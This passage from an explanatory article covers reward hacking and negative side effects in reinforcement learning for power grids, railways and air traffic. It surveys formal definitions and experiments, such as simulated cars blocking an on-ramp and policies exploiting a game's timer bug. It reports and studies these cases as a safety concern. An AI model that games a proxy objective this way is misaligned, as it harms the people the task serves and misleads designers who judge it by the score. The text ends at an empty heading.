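# Reward hacking and negative side effects in reinforcement-learning systems for safety-critical operations

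## How reinforcement learning is used in safety-critical operations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error how to make a series of decisions. The program receives a numerical reward after each decision, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. The method became known for mastering board games and video games. Power grid companies, railways and air traffic services now study it for work in which a bad decision can black out a region or bring two aircraft too close together.

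Engineers write the reward as a formula, and it rarely covers everything that they, the control-room staff and the public care about. This can lead to two main kinds of failure: reward hacking, in which a program earns a high score while doing its job badly, and negative side effects, in which it earns a high score but causes damage along the way. An example from the power grid introduces the technical terms needed to explain both.

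### One congested power line

A transmission grid carries electricity along high-voltage lines that meet at substations. Each line has a thermal limit, and operators call an overload congestion. If too much current flows for too long, the metal heats and expands and protection equipment disconnects the line, which pushes its load onto neighbouring lines and can start a cascade of disconnections. Operators can relieve congestion through redispatch, in which some power stations produce less and others more. Redispatch is expensive, and congestion as a whole cost German customers €4.25 billion in 2022, according to the French consultancy Artelys in *Trusted-AI tools to support operators in the Energy Transition* (2026). A cheaper remedy is to change the grid's topology by opening and closing switches inside substations so that the current takes another route. Choosing a topology is hard because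 there are so many options. A substation with ten connections and two busbars (the metal bars to which the connections attach) allows 512 arrangements, and five such substations together allow about 35 trillion.

Reinforcement learning turns this choice into a loop. The *state* describes the grid at one moment, for example the power flow on each line and the position of each switch. The *action* is a topology change, or no change at all. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps each state to an action, usually a neural network. After the action takes effect, the grid moves to a new state and the program receives a *reward*, say +1 if every line is within its limit and −10 for each line that is not.

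*AI for the operation of critical infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes the same loop as a Markov decision process. This process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function P(s′|s, a) for the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a horizon H, the number of steps. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action.

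An *episode* is one complete run, such as a week of grid operation, or less if the grid collapses early. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Designers often discount later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With one decision every five minutes and γ = 0.99, a reward a full day ahead counts for about 5.5 per cent of an immediate one. Training therefore does little to discourage a switching action that relieves one line now but overloads another tomorrow. This makes the discount factor part of the objective the designers set.

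A policy makes poor choices early in training, so no operator would let it learn on a live grid. Developers instead train it in a *simulator*, software that computes how power would flow after each action. Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, used a simulator to train a policy on a standard test grid with 14 nodes. They trained it on a single well-chosen scenario, then tested whether it could run the grid for a simulated week under other patterns of supply and demand. It succeeded in 965 of 1,000 scenarios. The test grid was much smaller than a merged European grid model described by Artelys, which has 120,000 nodes.

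### Why the reward is a stand-in

Grid operators want a secure supply at a tolerable cost, equipment that lasts, good relations with neighbouring grids, and other things they would mention only if something went wrong. These goals make up the *true reward*, and nobody has a formula for it. The program instead maximises a *proxy reward*, built from quantities that engineers can measure. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes an application to a provincial grid in East China, where the goal was to keep five transmission corridors below 90 per cent of their operating limits, with a penalty on the total amount of control action. The same article mentions that operators should not switch capacitors on and off too often in one day, a rule that a reward counting only overloads would ignore.

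*Reward hacking* means gaining proxy reward in a way that makes the true reward worse. For example, a policy penalized only for overloads on metered lines might push the excess current onto an unmetered line, which improves its score but leaves the grid overloaded. A *negative side effect* is harm that the proxy reward does not measure. For example, a policy might clear every overload but operate the same circuit breakers so often that they wear out years early.

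*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists reward hacking and negative side effects as separate problems, and much later work follows this division. The paper traces both to a wrong objective function, which would lead to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. In its account, side effects arise because an objective focused on one task implies indifference to the rest of the environment, while reward hacking arises because the objective function allows an easy solution that "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". The paper's other three problems (supervision that is impractical to give often, dangerous experiments during learning, and conditions that differ from those in training) can occur even when the objective is right.

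Side effects and reward hacking can be hard to separate in practice. A designer who learns that switching wears out the breakers can add a penalty for it, which makes the side effect part of the proxy reward. The policy may then hack the reward by finding a way around the penalty. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every disruption in advance. They thought side effects were worth tackling as a general problem as well as in individual designs, because very different tasks can have similar side effects. For example, knocking over furniture is probably bad in any task.

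### Three control rooms

Much of the recent European work on these applications comes from AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project (about €4 million, October 2023 to March 2027) whose partners include universities and the companies that run the networks. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), who come from across these organisations, compared three kinds of control room with help from the French and Dutch grid operators RTE and TenneT, the German and Swiss railways, and the Portuguese air traffic service.

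Grid engineers find remedies largely by hand. They test a change in a simulation with live and forecast data, and try another if it fails. Lines must stay within their limits both in the grid's current state and, typically, after the loss of any single element. Each decision has what Mussi and colleagues call a Last Time To Decide, which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in fifteen minutes and the remedy takes five, the operator has ten minutes to decide. Several control centres may have to coordinate, and operating rules specify in advance which operator leads. Operators want to remove overloads, make room for wind and solar power, and keep their own workload bearable, but these aims conflict. They also have to weigh how bad an event would be against how likely it is.

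Delays, defects and short-notice maintenance repeatedly disrupt dense railway timetables. Dispatchers in control centres repair the timetable by changing a train's speed, route or platform. They may have minutes to respond to an accident or technical failure, and between minutes and a few hours for a temporary obstruction. A local decision can spread delay across the network and into the rest of the day. Keeping one train on time means delaying another, and adding trains can strain the service for everyone.

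The air traffic case is about dividing airspace into sectors, each with its own controllers. Supervisors alone decide when to split or merge sectors, and they have no integrated tool for this. Mussi and colleagues distinguish decisions that supervisors make up to one or two hours ahead, such as before a planned military exercise, from those they must make within minutes, when a controller falls ill or an emergency occurs. Airlines, airports, air forces and the European network manager all have a say, but one person usually makes the final decision. Allowing more aircraft into a sector increases capacity, but it also puts more strain on the controller and raises the risk of a critical event. Last-minute rerouting adds flexibility but removes the predictability needed to plan neighbouring sectors.

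People settle conflicts between goals case by case, often without stating a rule, but the designer of a reward function has to settle them in advance and in numbers. The designer of a rail policy, for instance, must decide how many minutes of freight delay equal one minute of passenger delay, and the policy will apply that ratio in situations the designer never considered.

### Who decides

The harm a flawed reward can do depends on how the policy's output is used. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes three divisions of labour.

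In the most cautious arrangement, the software gathers information and may recommend actions, but a human carries out every action. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes such an assistant for the grid, built around a policy originally trained to act alone. The assistant presents a ranked list of topology changes, the operator tests candidates in a power-flow simulation, and a change is applied to the live grid only if the operator confirms it.

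Under joint decision-making, a human and the software both observe the network, and both can decide and act. They need to communicate their actions to each other, and ideally each learns from the other's choices. On a railway, the software might explore alternative timetables while the dispatcher checks them against facts the software lacks, and the software might in turn check the dispatcher's ideas.

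In supervised automation, the software controls whole functions, while a human starts and combines them, watches the results, and takes over after a fault. Air traffic designers also consider an intermediate step, "management by consent", in which the software acts once a human approves. In the most automated systems, the human can only revise a decision after it has taken effect. Regulations increasingly require human oversight, but Mussi and colleagues consider it an open question how far oversight is feasible in such systems.

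Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that systems that only output a recommendation, such as speech software, have relatively limited potential to cause harm, while systems with direct control can cause harm that people cannot necessarily correct. This argument applies to a control room only if the operator has the time and means to test the advice. An operator watching several screens ten minutes before a line disconnects may simply accept the top recommendation, which then works much like direct control. Mussi and colleagues warn of a related hypothetical case, in which an operator trusts the software during a grid emergency and neglects a necessary manual intervention, and a local overload grows into a widespread outage.

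### What is in use, on trial and in simulation

Some grid control rooms use artificial intelligence, but the best-documented tools there are not known to use reinforcement learning. The Dutch operator TenneT uses GridOptions, which recommends topology changes for the same or the following day, according to *GridOptions Tool* by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues. It uses an optimisation method to search for several good but different plans, and leaves the choice and execution to the operator. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, one of whom works at TenneT, call it one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a grid control room and say that deployment of such tools is still at an early stage. A survey by Britain's system operator, NESO, found partly developed and working tools for optimising topology at 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, but it was not limited to tools that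 use reinforcement learning.

Switzerland has gone further towards automation. Swissgrid's Optimizer activates control energy, the reserve power that balances generation and consumption. Steiner writes in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that it began as an advisory tool, which operators hardly used, partly because it took too much of their time. Between January and May 2025 the company turned it into an autopilot, and operators now check its results instead of approving each step. Steiner does not name the learning method, but the case is relevant to any advisory policy because it shows that a recommendation tool can become automatic within months for reasons of convenience.

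The clearest examples of reinforcement learning in a control centre come from China. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (2020) describes a prototype in Jiangsu province that exchanged data with the live energy management system every five minutes and computed voltage-control actions in under 20 milliseconds. The 2025 East China article reports a similar installation that also handles overloaded lines. For the five corridors, its developers trained the policy on 67 per cent of 51,891 snapshots of real operating conditions and tested it on the rest. The policy brought the flows within the chosen limits in at most three rounds of adjustment. The data were real, but a power-flow solver evaluated the actions, and the article does not make clear whether any of them changed the settings of physical equipment. The results therefore come from a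 trial in an operational setting and are not evidence of safe autonomous operation.

The use of reinforcement learning in air traffic control is at an earlier stage. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a digital twin (a detailed simulator fed with operational records) of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes one of the project's several agents, trained by reinforcement learning. In 2025 the industry body CANSO published the project's report that its agents had failed their first trial test. The team blamed a lack of processing power and judged the underlying design sound, but a repeat of the test would have to confirm this. Aerospace America reported plans for a 2026 experiment with real-time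 traffic data. *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace*, which NATS published in March 2026, still described Bluebird as long-term research.

As far as the published record shows, railway applications of reinforcement learning remain in simulators. Existing traffic-management systems rely heavily on conventional operations research, while researchers test reinforcement learning with many cooperating agents in environments such as Flatland, a simplified railway world. The AI4REALNET project also uses Flatland, along with Grid2Op for power grids and BlueSky for air traffic. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's progress report for the year to September 2025 on the EU's research portal CORDIS, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, some with simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures. It also reports that an imitation-learning agent outperformed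 the project's deep reinforcement-learning baselines. In *AINETUS* in February 2026, the project's coordinator, Bessa, announced plans to integrate, but not yet deploy, the software components on a virtual machine at RTE that April.

Success in simulation has not settled whether reinforcement learning can control real power grids, even though grids are the most studied case. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark researchers developed with grid operators, starts from the finding that existing methods struggle with the uncertainty, long time horizons and hard physical limits of real systems. Artelys, which entered an agent in a 2023 grid-control competition, singles out the difficulty of building data sets to train and validate the models and of supplying them with data in operation.

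Funding for AI in grid operations is growing, as is interest in it. The US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time (Larson, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, 2026). Operators are more reserved about handing over control. In October, Khan wrote on behalf of PJM, which runs the transmission grid in much of the eastern United States, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" (*First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, 2026).

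## When a proxy reward can be hacked

A proxy reward almost always differs from the true reward somewhere, but many differences are harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, changes the policies' returns but not their ranking. The dangerous differences reverse the ranking of two policies, so that switching from one to the other raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. Since 2022, researchers have tried to state exactly when such reversals exist and which count as reward hacking, but they have not agreed on one definition.

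### Unhackable rewards

The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). It applies to two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, in a fixed environment and over a chosen set of policies. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under R₁, and J₂(π) its expected return under R₂. The two rewards are *hackable* if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

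J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are *unhackable* on a set of policies if no switch from one policy π to another policy π′ in the set raises one return and lowers the other. A switch that raises one return and leaves the other unchanged does not make the rewards hackable.

Some rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A reward is *trivial* if every policy in the set earns the same return, so there is nothing to learn. Two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies in the same order, but a designer who could guarantee that would already have the true reward for all practical purposes. Skalse and colleagues asked whether a useful proxy could be unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward.

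"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. If the robot either cleans each room or leaves it, there are eight possible policies. If the owner forgets to mention the kitchen, the proxy is [1, 1, 0]. This proxy can't be hacked with those eight policies, because no switch between them raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. If the owner mentions only the attic, the proxy is [1, 0, 0], which can be hacked. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on this proxy and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

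Ignoring differences in importance can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy can be hacked, because it scores the attic and bedroom together at twice the kitchen, although they are worth only 2.5. Roughly, an omission is safe when everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing the reward includes. Wear on circuit breakers, goodwill with neighbouring grids and the operator's workload may each matter little compared with an overload, but a grid operator would have to show that they also matter little combined.

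### Why random choices remove the exception

Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy reward stops being harmless once the robot can act at random. A policy that tosses a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and doing nothing on tails, has an expected return of 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Switching from the kitchen policy to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy return but halves the true return.

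Skalse and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose among actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent or one of them is trivial. The proof rests on a way of writing the return. Let F(s, a) be the policy's occupancy measure, the discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. Then

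J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The return depends on the policy only through these counts, and it is linear in them.

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward as an arrow. A policy's return grows as its point moves in the direction of the arrow. Any part of a reward that adds the same amount to every policy's return can be ignored. Policies that give every action some probability fill a region with volume, so a small step is possible in every direction from any point inside it. If the arrows for the proxy and true rewards point in different directions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other, so the policies at its two ends form a reversal. This is impossible only if the arrows point the same way, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

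The argument still applies even if training finds only policies whose return is close to the best possible, or if the finished policy hardly ever acts at random, because either restriction leaves a region of policies with volume, however small.

A finite set of policies is different, because the points have gaps between them. Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy then always exists, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later found that the theorem needs another condition, that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. This correction rarely matters in practice. The proof gradually turns the true reward's arrow towards a direction that would reverse the ranking of two policies. Some pair of policies must become tied before any ranking reverses, and the reward at that moment is a useful unhackable proxy because it is not equivalent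 to the original but reverses no rankings.

These environments have a finite number of deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. A controller that always carries out its top-ranked plan therefore falls under the more favourable theorem. But a designer may have few ways to simplify the reward. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 possible rankings of these policies, and in each of the 12 a designer can tie only two of the six pairs of policies without making the reward trivial. A designer who lacks the true reward cannot use the theorem to construct a proxy, because the proof constructs the proxy from the true reward.

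Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It is symmetric, so a behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return counts against a proxy as much as the opposite. In their example, a dishwashing agent could in principle solve climate change. That policy would make the proxy hackable, although training on dishes is very unlikely to find it. They suggest ignoring small reversals, or weighting each reversal by how likely it is to occur in training, and they stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They advise treating a learned reward as a means of obtaining a policy in a controlled setting, and validating that policy before deployment.

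### Reversals caused by the simulator

A flawed simulator can reverse the ranking of two policies even when the reward is correct. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the definition of hackability to this case. Two models of an environment are *exploitable* if one policy does better than another in the first model but worse in the second. Over any set of policies with volume, this is true of every two models that are neither trivial nor equivalent. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues follows from the proof as a special case. For finite sets of policies, however, a harmless approximation is no longer guaranteed to exist.

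The same paper therefore offers a graded version that ignores reversals below a chosen size. The size it can rule out depends on how far ahead the policy plans. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most 0.001 in total variation distance, a measure of the gap between two distributions. With a discount factor of 0.9, the highest possible return is 10, and the formula rules out reversals larger than about 0.09 in both models. With a factor of 0.99, the highest return is 100 and the limit rises to about 9. The same simulator error thus allows reversals of up to about 9% of the maximum return, compared with 0.9% at the shorter horizon. These are worst-case limits, and the reversals in a particular simulator may be far smaller.

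### Hacking relative to a base policy

If nearly every proxy is hackable, calling a proxy hackable does not help an engineer choose between proxies. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking based on a comparison with a base policy, such as typical human driving. The base policy is used both to separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal and to set the level of true reward below which the result counts as hacking.

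They write the return of a policy π under a reward R as

J(π, R) = (1 − γ) E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …].

The factor (1 − γ) turns the discounted sum into a weighted average reward per step. Now let π₀ be the base policy, R the true reward and R̃ the proxy. The correlation between the two rewards is

r = E₀[ (R̃(s, a) − J(π₀, R̃)) / σ̃ × (R(s, a) − J(π₀, R)) / σ ].

E₀ is the average over the states and actions that the base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them, and σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of the two rewards over those same visits. r is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, and R̃ qualifies as a proxy if r is greater than zero.

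Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimised for the proxy, earns less true reward than the base policy:

J(π, R) < J(π₀, R).

The proxy itself is hackable if at least one of the policies that are optimal for it falls below this threshold.

The correlation requirement reflects how people choose proxies. A designer pictures normal operation and picks a quantity that rises when things go well. Rewards learned from data also fit the definition. If a learned reward's mean squared error, measured over the states and actions the base policy visits, is at most a tenth of the variance of the true reward, r is at least 0.9. But r does not depend on states and actions that the base policy never reaches, where the proxy and true rewards may differ by any amount.

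Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five simulated settings. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but unrestricted training on the proxy brought the true reward below the threshold. In a simulated pandemic where the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, the true reward fell from −12.3 under the base policy to −29.6. The researchers could calculate these numbers because each simulation had a computable true reward. An operator would have to estimate both sides of the inequality from costs, outage records and expert judgement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition as a less strict alternative to that of Skalse and colleagues, and Laidlaw and colleagues use it to derive a guarantee for policies that stay close to the base policy.

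### One car waits to merge

One of the five settings was a traffic simulator. The proxy reward was the average speed of all cars, and a trained policy learned to block a highway on-ramp. An invented example with round numbers shows why blocking the ramp raises the proxy reward.

Suppose an automated car is waiting on a ramp to join 20 cars on a highway, and the proxy reward is the mean speed of all 21 cars. If the automated car merges, the others slow down a little and all 21 travel at 28 m/s. If it stays stopped on the ramp and never merges, the other 20 travel at 30 m/s and the mean speed is (20 × 30 + 0) / 21 = 28.6 m/s, so stopping earns a higher proxy reward than merging.

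The true reward is the mean travel time over a 3 km stretch, where lower is better. If the car merges, every trip takes 3,000 / 28 = 107 s. If it stops, twenty trips take 100 s each and the remaining trip never ends. Counting that trip as 600 s for this example gives a mean of (20 × 100 + 600) / 21 = 124 s.

| The automated car | Mean speed (proxy) | Mean travel time (true reward) |
|---|---|---|
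| merges | 28.0 m/s | 107 s |
| stops on the ramp | 28.6 m/s | 124 s |

The two rows show a reversal as Skalse and colleagues define it. With merging as the base policy, they also show reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, provided that higher speed correlates with shorter travel time when drivers merge normally. Suppose traffic after a merge moves at 27, 28 or 29 m/s, equally often. The trips take 111, 107 and 103 s, and if each merge counts as a single decision, the correlation between speed and short travel times is above 0.999. A designer with records of a thousand ordinary merges would find speed an almost perfect proxy, because none of those drivers stopped permanently on the ramp.

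The result also depends on counting the stuck car as 600 s. Stopping worsens the mean travel time only if that car counts for more than 250 s. At 200 s, the mean would be 105 s, and leaving one driver stranded would count as an improvement. Whether a policy counts as hacking can therefore depend on the penalty the designer chooses for a rare, bad outcome.

### The link to Goodhart's law

The pattern is older than reinforcement learning. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in the 1970s, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. For example, a higher average speed goes with a shorter travel time as long as drivers don't choose routes to raise their average speed.

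*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines the law more narrowly, as the case where optimising the proxy first improves the true return but beyond some point makes it worse. This is one form of reward hacking, since a policy may also do harm from the start. The paper explains the reversal with the same geometry of visit counts. Inside the region of possible policies, following the proxy's arrow also raises the true return, provided the angle between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow is less than 90 degrees. At the edge, training can no longer follow the proxy's arrow directly and moves along the boundary instead. If the boundary slopes the wrong way, the proxy return still rises while the true return falls.

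Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards. In 19.3 per cent of them, the true reward rose and then fell as the proxy was optimised more strongly. Nearly all such pairs of rewards are hackable in the strict sense, so the result supports the caution of Skalse and colleagues that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. It is little help in estimating the odds for a real grid or railway, where engineers choose the reward deliberately and there are far more possible policies.

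### An exploit that still beats the base policy

The two definitions give different results if the merging example changes slightly. Suppose human drivers merge clumsily and slow all 21 cars to 24 m/s, so the base policy's travel time is now 125 s. The automated car still blocks the ramp, with an average travel time of 124 s, but because this is now slightly better than the base policy, it no longer counts as reward hacking under the threshold of Laidlaw and colleagues. Under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, the rewards remain hackable because a skilful merge at 28 m/s would have a lower mean speed but a better travel time than blocking.

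Laidlaw and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue that a mediocre result is not necessarily hacking, and that a designer still gains from using a policy that beats the base policy. But such a policy can still do much worse than one trained directly on the true reward. In their pandemic simulation, the base policy scored −12.3 and a policy trained on the true reward scored −2.7, so a policy that exploited the proxy could score anywhere between the two without counting as hacking.

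For safety work the threshold alone is too lenient, because an exploit that is harmless on average today may become harmful later. If four automated cars wait on the ramp instead of one, and all four stop, the mean speed is 25 m/s, so stopping still scores higher on the proxy than a clumsy merge, at 24 m/s. But the mean travel time rises to 183 s, and the same policy goes from slightly better than human drivers to much worse. An engineer would therefore want to find the exploit before more automated cars use the ramp.

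### A proxy that was never reasonable

Suppose someone trains a policy on −R, the opposite of the true reward R. The outcome will be terrible, and the two rewards are hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this is not reward hacking, because −R was never a proxy for anything the designer wanted. Their definition excludes this case because the correlation between −R and R is −1.

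Weak proxies are harder to classify because any correlation above zero meets the definition. A reward with r = 0.01 is formally a proxy, so a bad result from training on it counts as hacking, even though it might be fairer to blame a careless choice of objective. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead requires a sufficient correlation, and trains a policy against the whole set of rewards that meet that requirement.

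*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking without a base policy: hacking occurs when the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward for at least one state-action pair. This definition is useful for correcting the proxy because it shows where the proxy is wrong, but it requires the two rewards to share a scale. Adding 1,000 to every proxy reward would meet the definition even in a continuing task where the addition doesn't change how policies rank. In the merging example, the proxy is in metres per second and the true reward is in seconds, so the two cannot be compared until someone converts one into the other.

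### No agreed base policy

The clumsy drivers also show that the choice of base policy matters a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues used a standard formula that approximates human driving. A control room could use any of several base policies, such as its own staff's decisions from last year, an existing optimisation program, or taking no action unless a limit is at risk. Each gives a different correlation and threshold, and staff on different shifts may handle the same overload differently. A company that wants its new software to look safe could compare it with a weak base policy.

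Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that the base policy is a free parameter, so a policy can do worse than an excellent base policy without harming anyone. A single threshold also gives the same label to a policy that falls just short of it and one that causes a disaster. They make the related criticism of the definition by Skalse and colleagues that knowing two rewards are hackable does not reveal whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful.

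They propose to measure from what would happen if no agent were deployed. For a control room, that would mean that the staff carry on without the new software. This removes some of the freedom to choose, although someone still has to predict how the staff would have performed. For the other end of the scale they use the *orthogonal value*, the return from a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as states drawn at random. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, between 0 and 1, if

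V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅,

where V∅ is the value without the agent and V⊥ the orthogonal value. In their toy example V∅ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so a policy worth 3.9 has undone half of the benefit that people had built up. They developed the measure with far more powerful AI systems in mind and have not applied it to infrastructure. For a power grid, switches set at random would presumably mean a blackout, which would put worn-out breakers near one end of the scale and a regional outage near the other.

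## What stronger optimisation does to a flawed reward

A hackable proxy reward does no harm until training finds a policy that hacks it. A larger network trained for longer may find one that a small network trained briefly would miss. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulators, trained policies of differing capability on each proxy, and scored the policies on a separate reward that they had designated as the true one. With five of the nine proxies, more capable policies earned less true reward, and in four of those five cases the drop was sudden.

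### Four simulators and nine proxies

In the traffic simulator, the policy sets the acceleration of a few automated cars among simulated human drivers. It observes only the position and speed of those cars and of the cars directly ahead of and behind them. One road layout has a ramp joining a highway, and another narrows from four lanes to two and then to one.

The epidemic simulator models the spread of COVID-19 using data from Austin, Texas. Each day the policy receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or keeps the current restrictions, which have five levels. The insulin simulator extends one approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Every five minutes, the policy doses a patient with type 1 diabetes based on the last four hours of glucose readings and doses. The fourth task is the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river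 and shoots at enemies.

Pan and colleagues sorted the flaws in their proxies into three types:

- *Misweighting* means that the proxy contains the right goals in the wrong proportions. A traffic reward might count both travel time and hard acceleration, which raises emissions, but penalise the acceleration too little.
- An *ontological* error means that the proxy captures a concept with the wrong quantity, such as measuring congestion by average speed instead of travel time.
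- A *scope* error means that the proxy measures the right thing in too small an area. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets, much as a grid policy might push current onto an unmetered line.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | misweighting | no | no |
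| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | misweighting | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed replaces travel time | ontological | yes | yes |
| Traffic | measures speed only near the merge | scope | yes | yes |
| Epidemic | penalises harm to health too little | misweighting | no | no |
| Epidemic | ignores political cost | ontological | yes | yes |
| Atari | gives smooth movement too little weight | misweighting | no | no |
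| Atari | rewards survival with little shooting | ontological | no | no |
| Insulin | health risk replaces cost | ontological | yes | no |

Three of the four ontological errors caused damage, compared with one of the four misweightings, but nine cases are too few to rank the types of error by danger.

### Four ways to make a policy more capable

Pan and colleagues define optimisation power as the range of policies that training can effectively search. They increased it mainly by enlarging the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. The table's last two columns show what happened as the networks grew.

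Larger networks are not always more capable, so the researchers also varied three other factors, each in one simulator. In the Atari game, they trained agents for longer on the proxy that gives smooth movement too little weight. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward fell. The table lists this proxy as harmless because larger networks did not lower the true reward, so the count of five depends on using network size as the measure of capability.

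In the traffic simulator, the policy's chosen acceleration for a car was rounded to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic simulator, testing more of the population gave the policy a better picture of the outbreak. The proxy reward again stayed about the same, while the true reward fell slightly.

Finer control and better measurements are ordinary control-room upgrades. If these results also hold for power grids, a grid company that installs better sensors would need to recheck its policy, even if the reward function has not changed and the old policy behaved well.

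### Merging, lockdown and insulin

The merging task is the source of the blocked-ramp example. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. The researchers judged one network with only four hidden units acceptable. Larger networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp, which raised both average speed and average travel time.

In the epidemic task, the proxy included infections and the severity of restrictions but not political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions much earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the policy scored very well on the proxy. The true reward fell because the policy imposed strict rules when the public could see few signs of an epidemic, which Pan and colleagues assumed would provoke unrest.

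In the insulin task, the proxy was a medical measure of the patient's risk and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit would pay for about 4,200 units. At those prices, the extra insulin still cost more than the avoided visits saved.

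The Atari game shows that a flawed proxy can also work well. The true reward was the game score, while the proxy rewarded staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. But some policies exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, which earned a high proxy reward.

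### Why a positive correlation did not help

Pan and colleagues found that a policy can hack a proxy reward even when the proxy correlates positively with the true reward. They ran 30 simulated episodes with each of two versions of a policy, one from the first 1 per cent of training and one from the point at which it earned the most proxy reward. The two rewards were clearly correlated in most cases, and the correlation was weaker but still high for the later version.

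The correlation between proxy and true returns can stay high despite hacking because it compares episodes under a single policy, while hacking is a difference between policies. In an invented version of the epidemic task with a mild, a medium and a severe outbreak, a small network gets proxy returns of −2, −4 and −6 and true returns of −5, −7 and −9. A larger network that locks down early gets proxy returns of −1, −3 and −5 and true returns of −12, −14 and −16. Within each network the correlation is perfect, because a milder outbreak raises both returns by the same amount. But switching to the larger network raises the proxy return by 1 and lowers the true return by 7 in every outbreak.

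The correlation between proxy and true rewards still gives some indication of the risk of hacking. In the experiments, reward pairs with a very high correlation showed no hacking. The worst hacking occurred in the merging task with average speed as the proxy, the only task with a negative correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for the same task, but theirs came from human-like driving, and the two teams measured correlation differently.

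### Why weaker policies gave little warning

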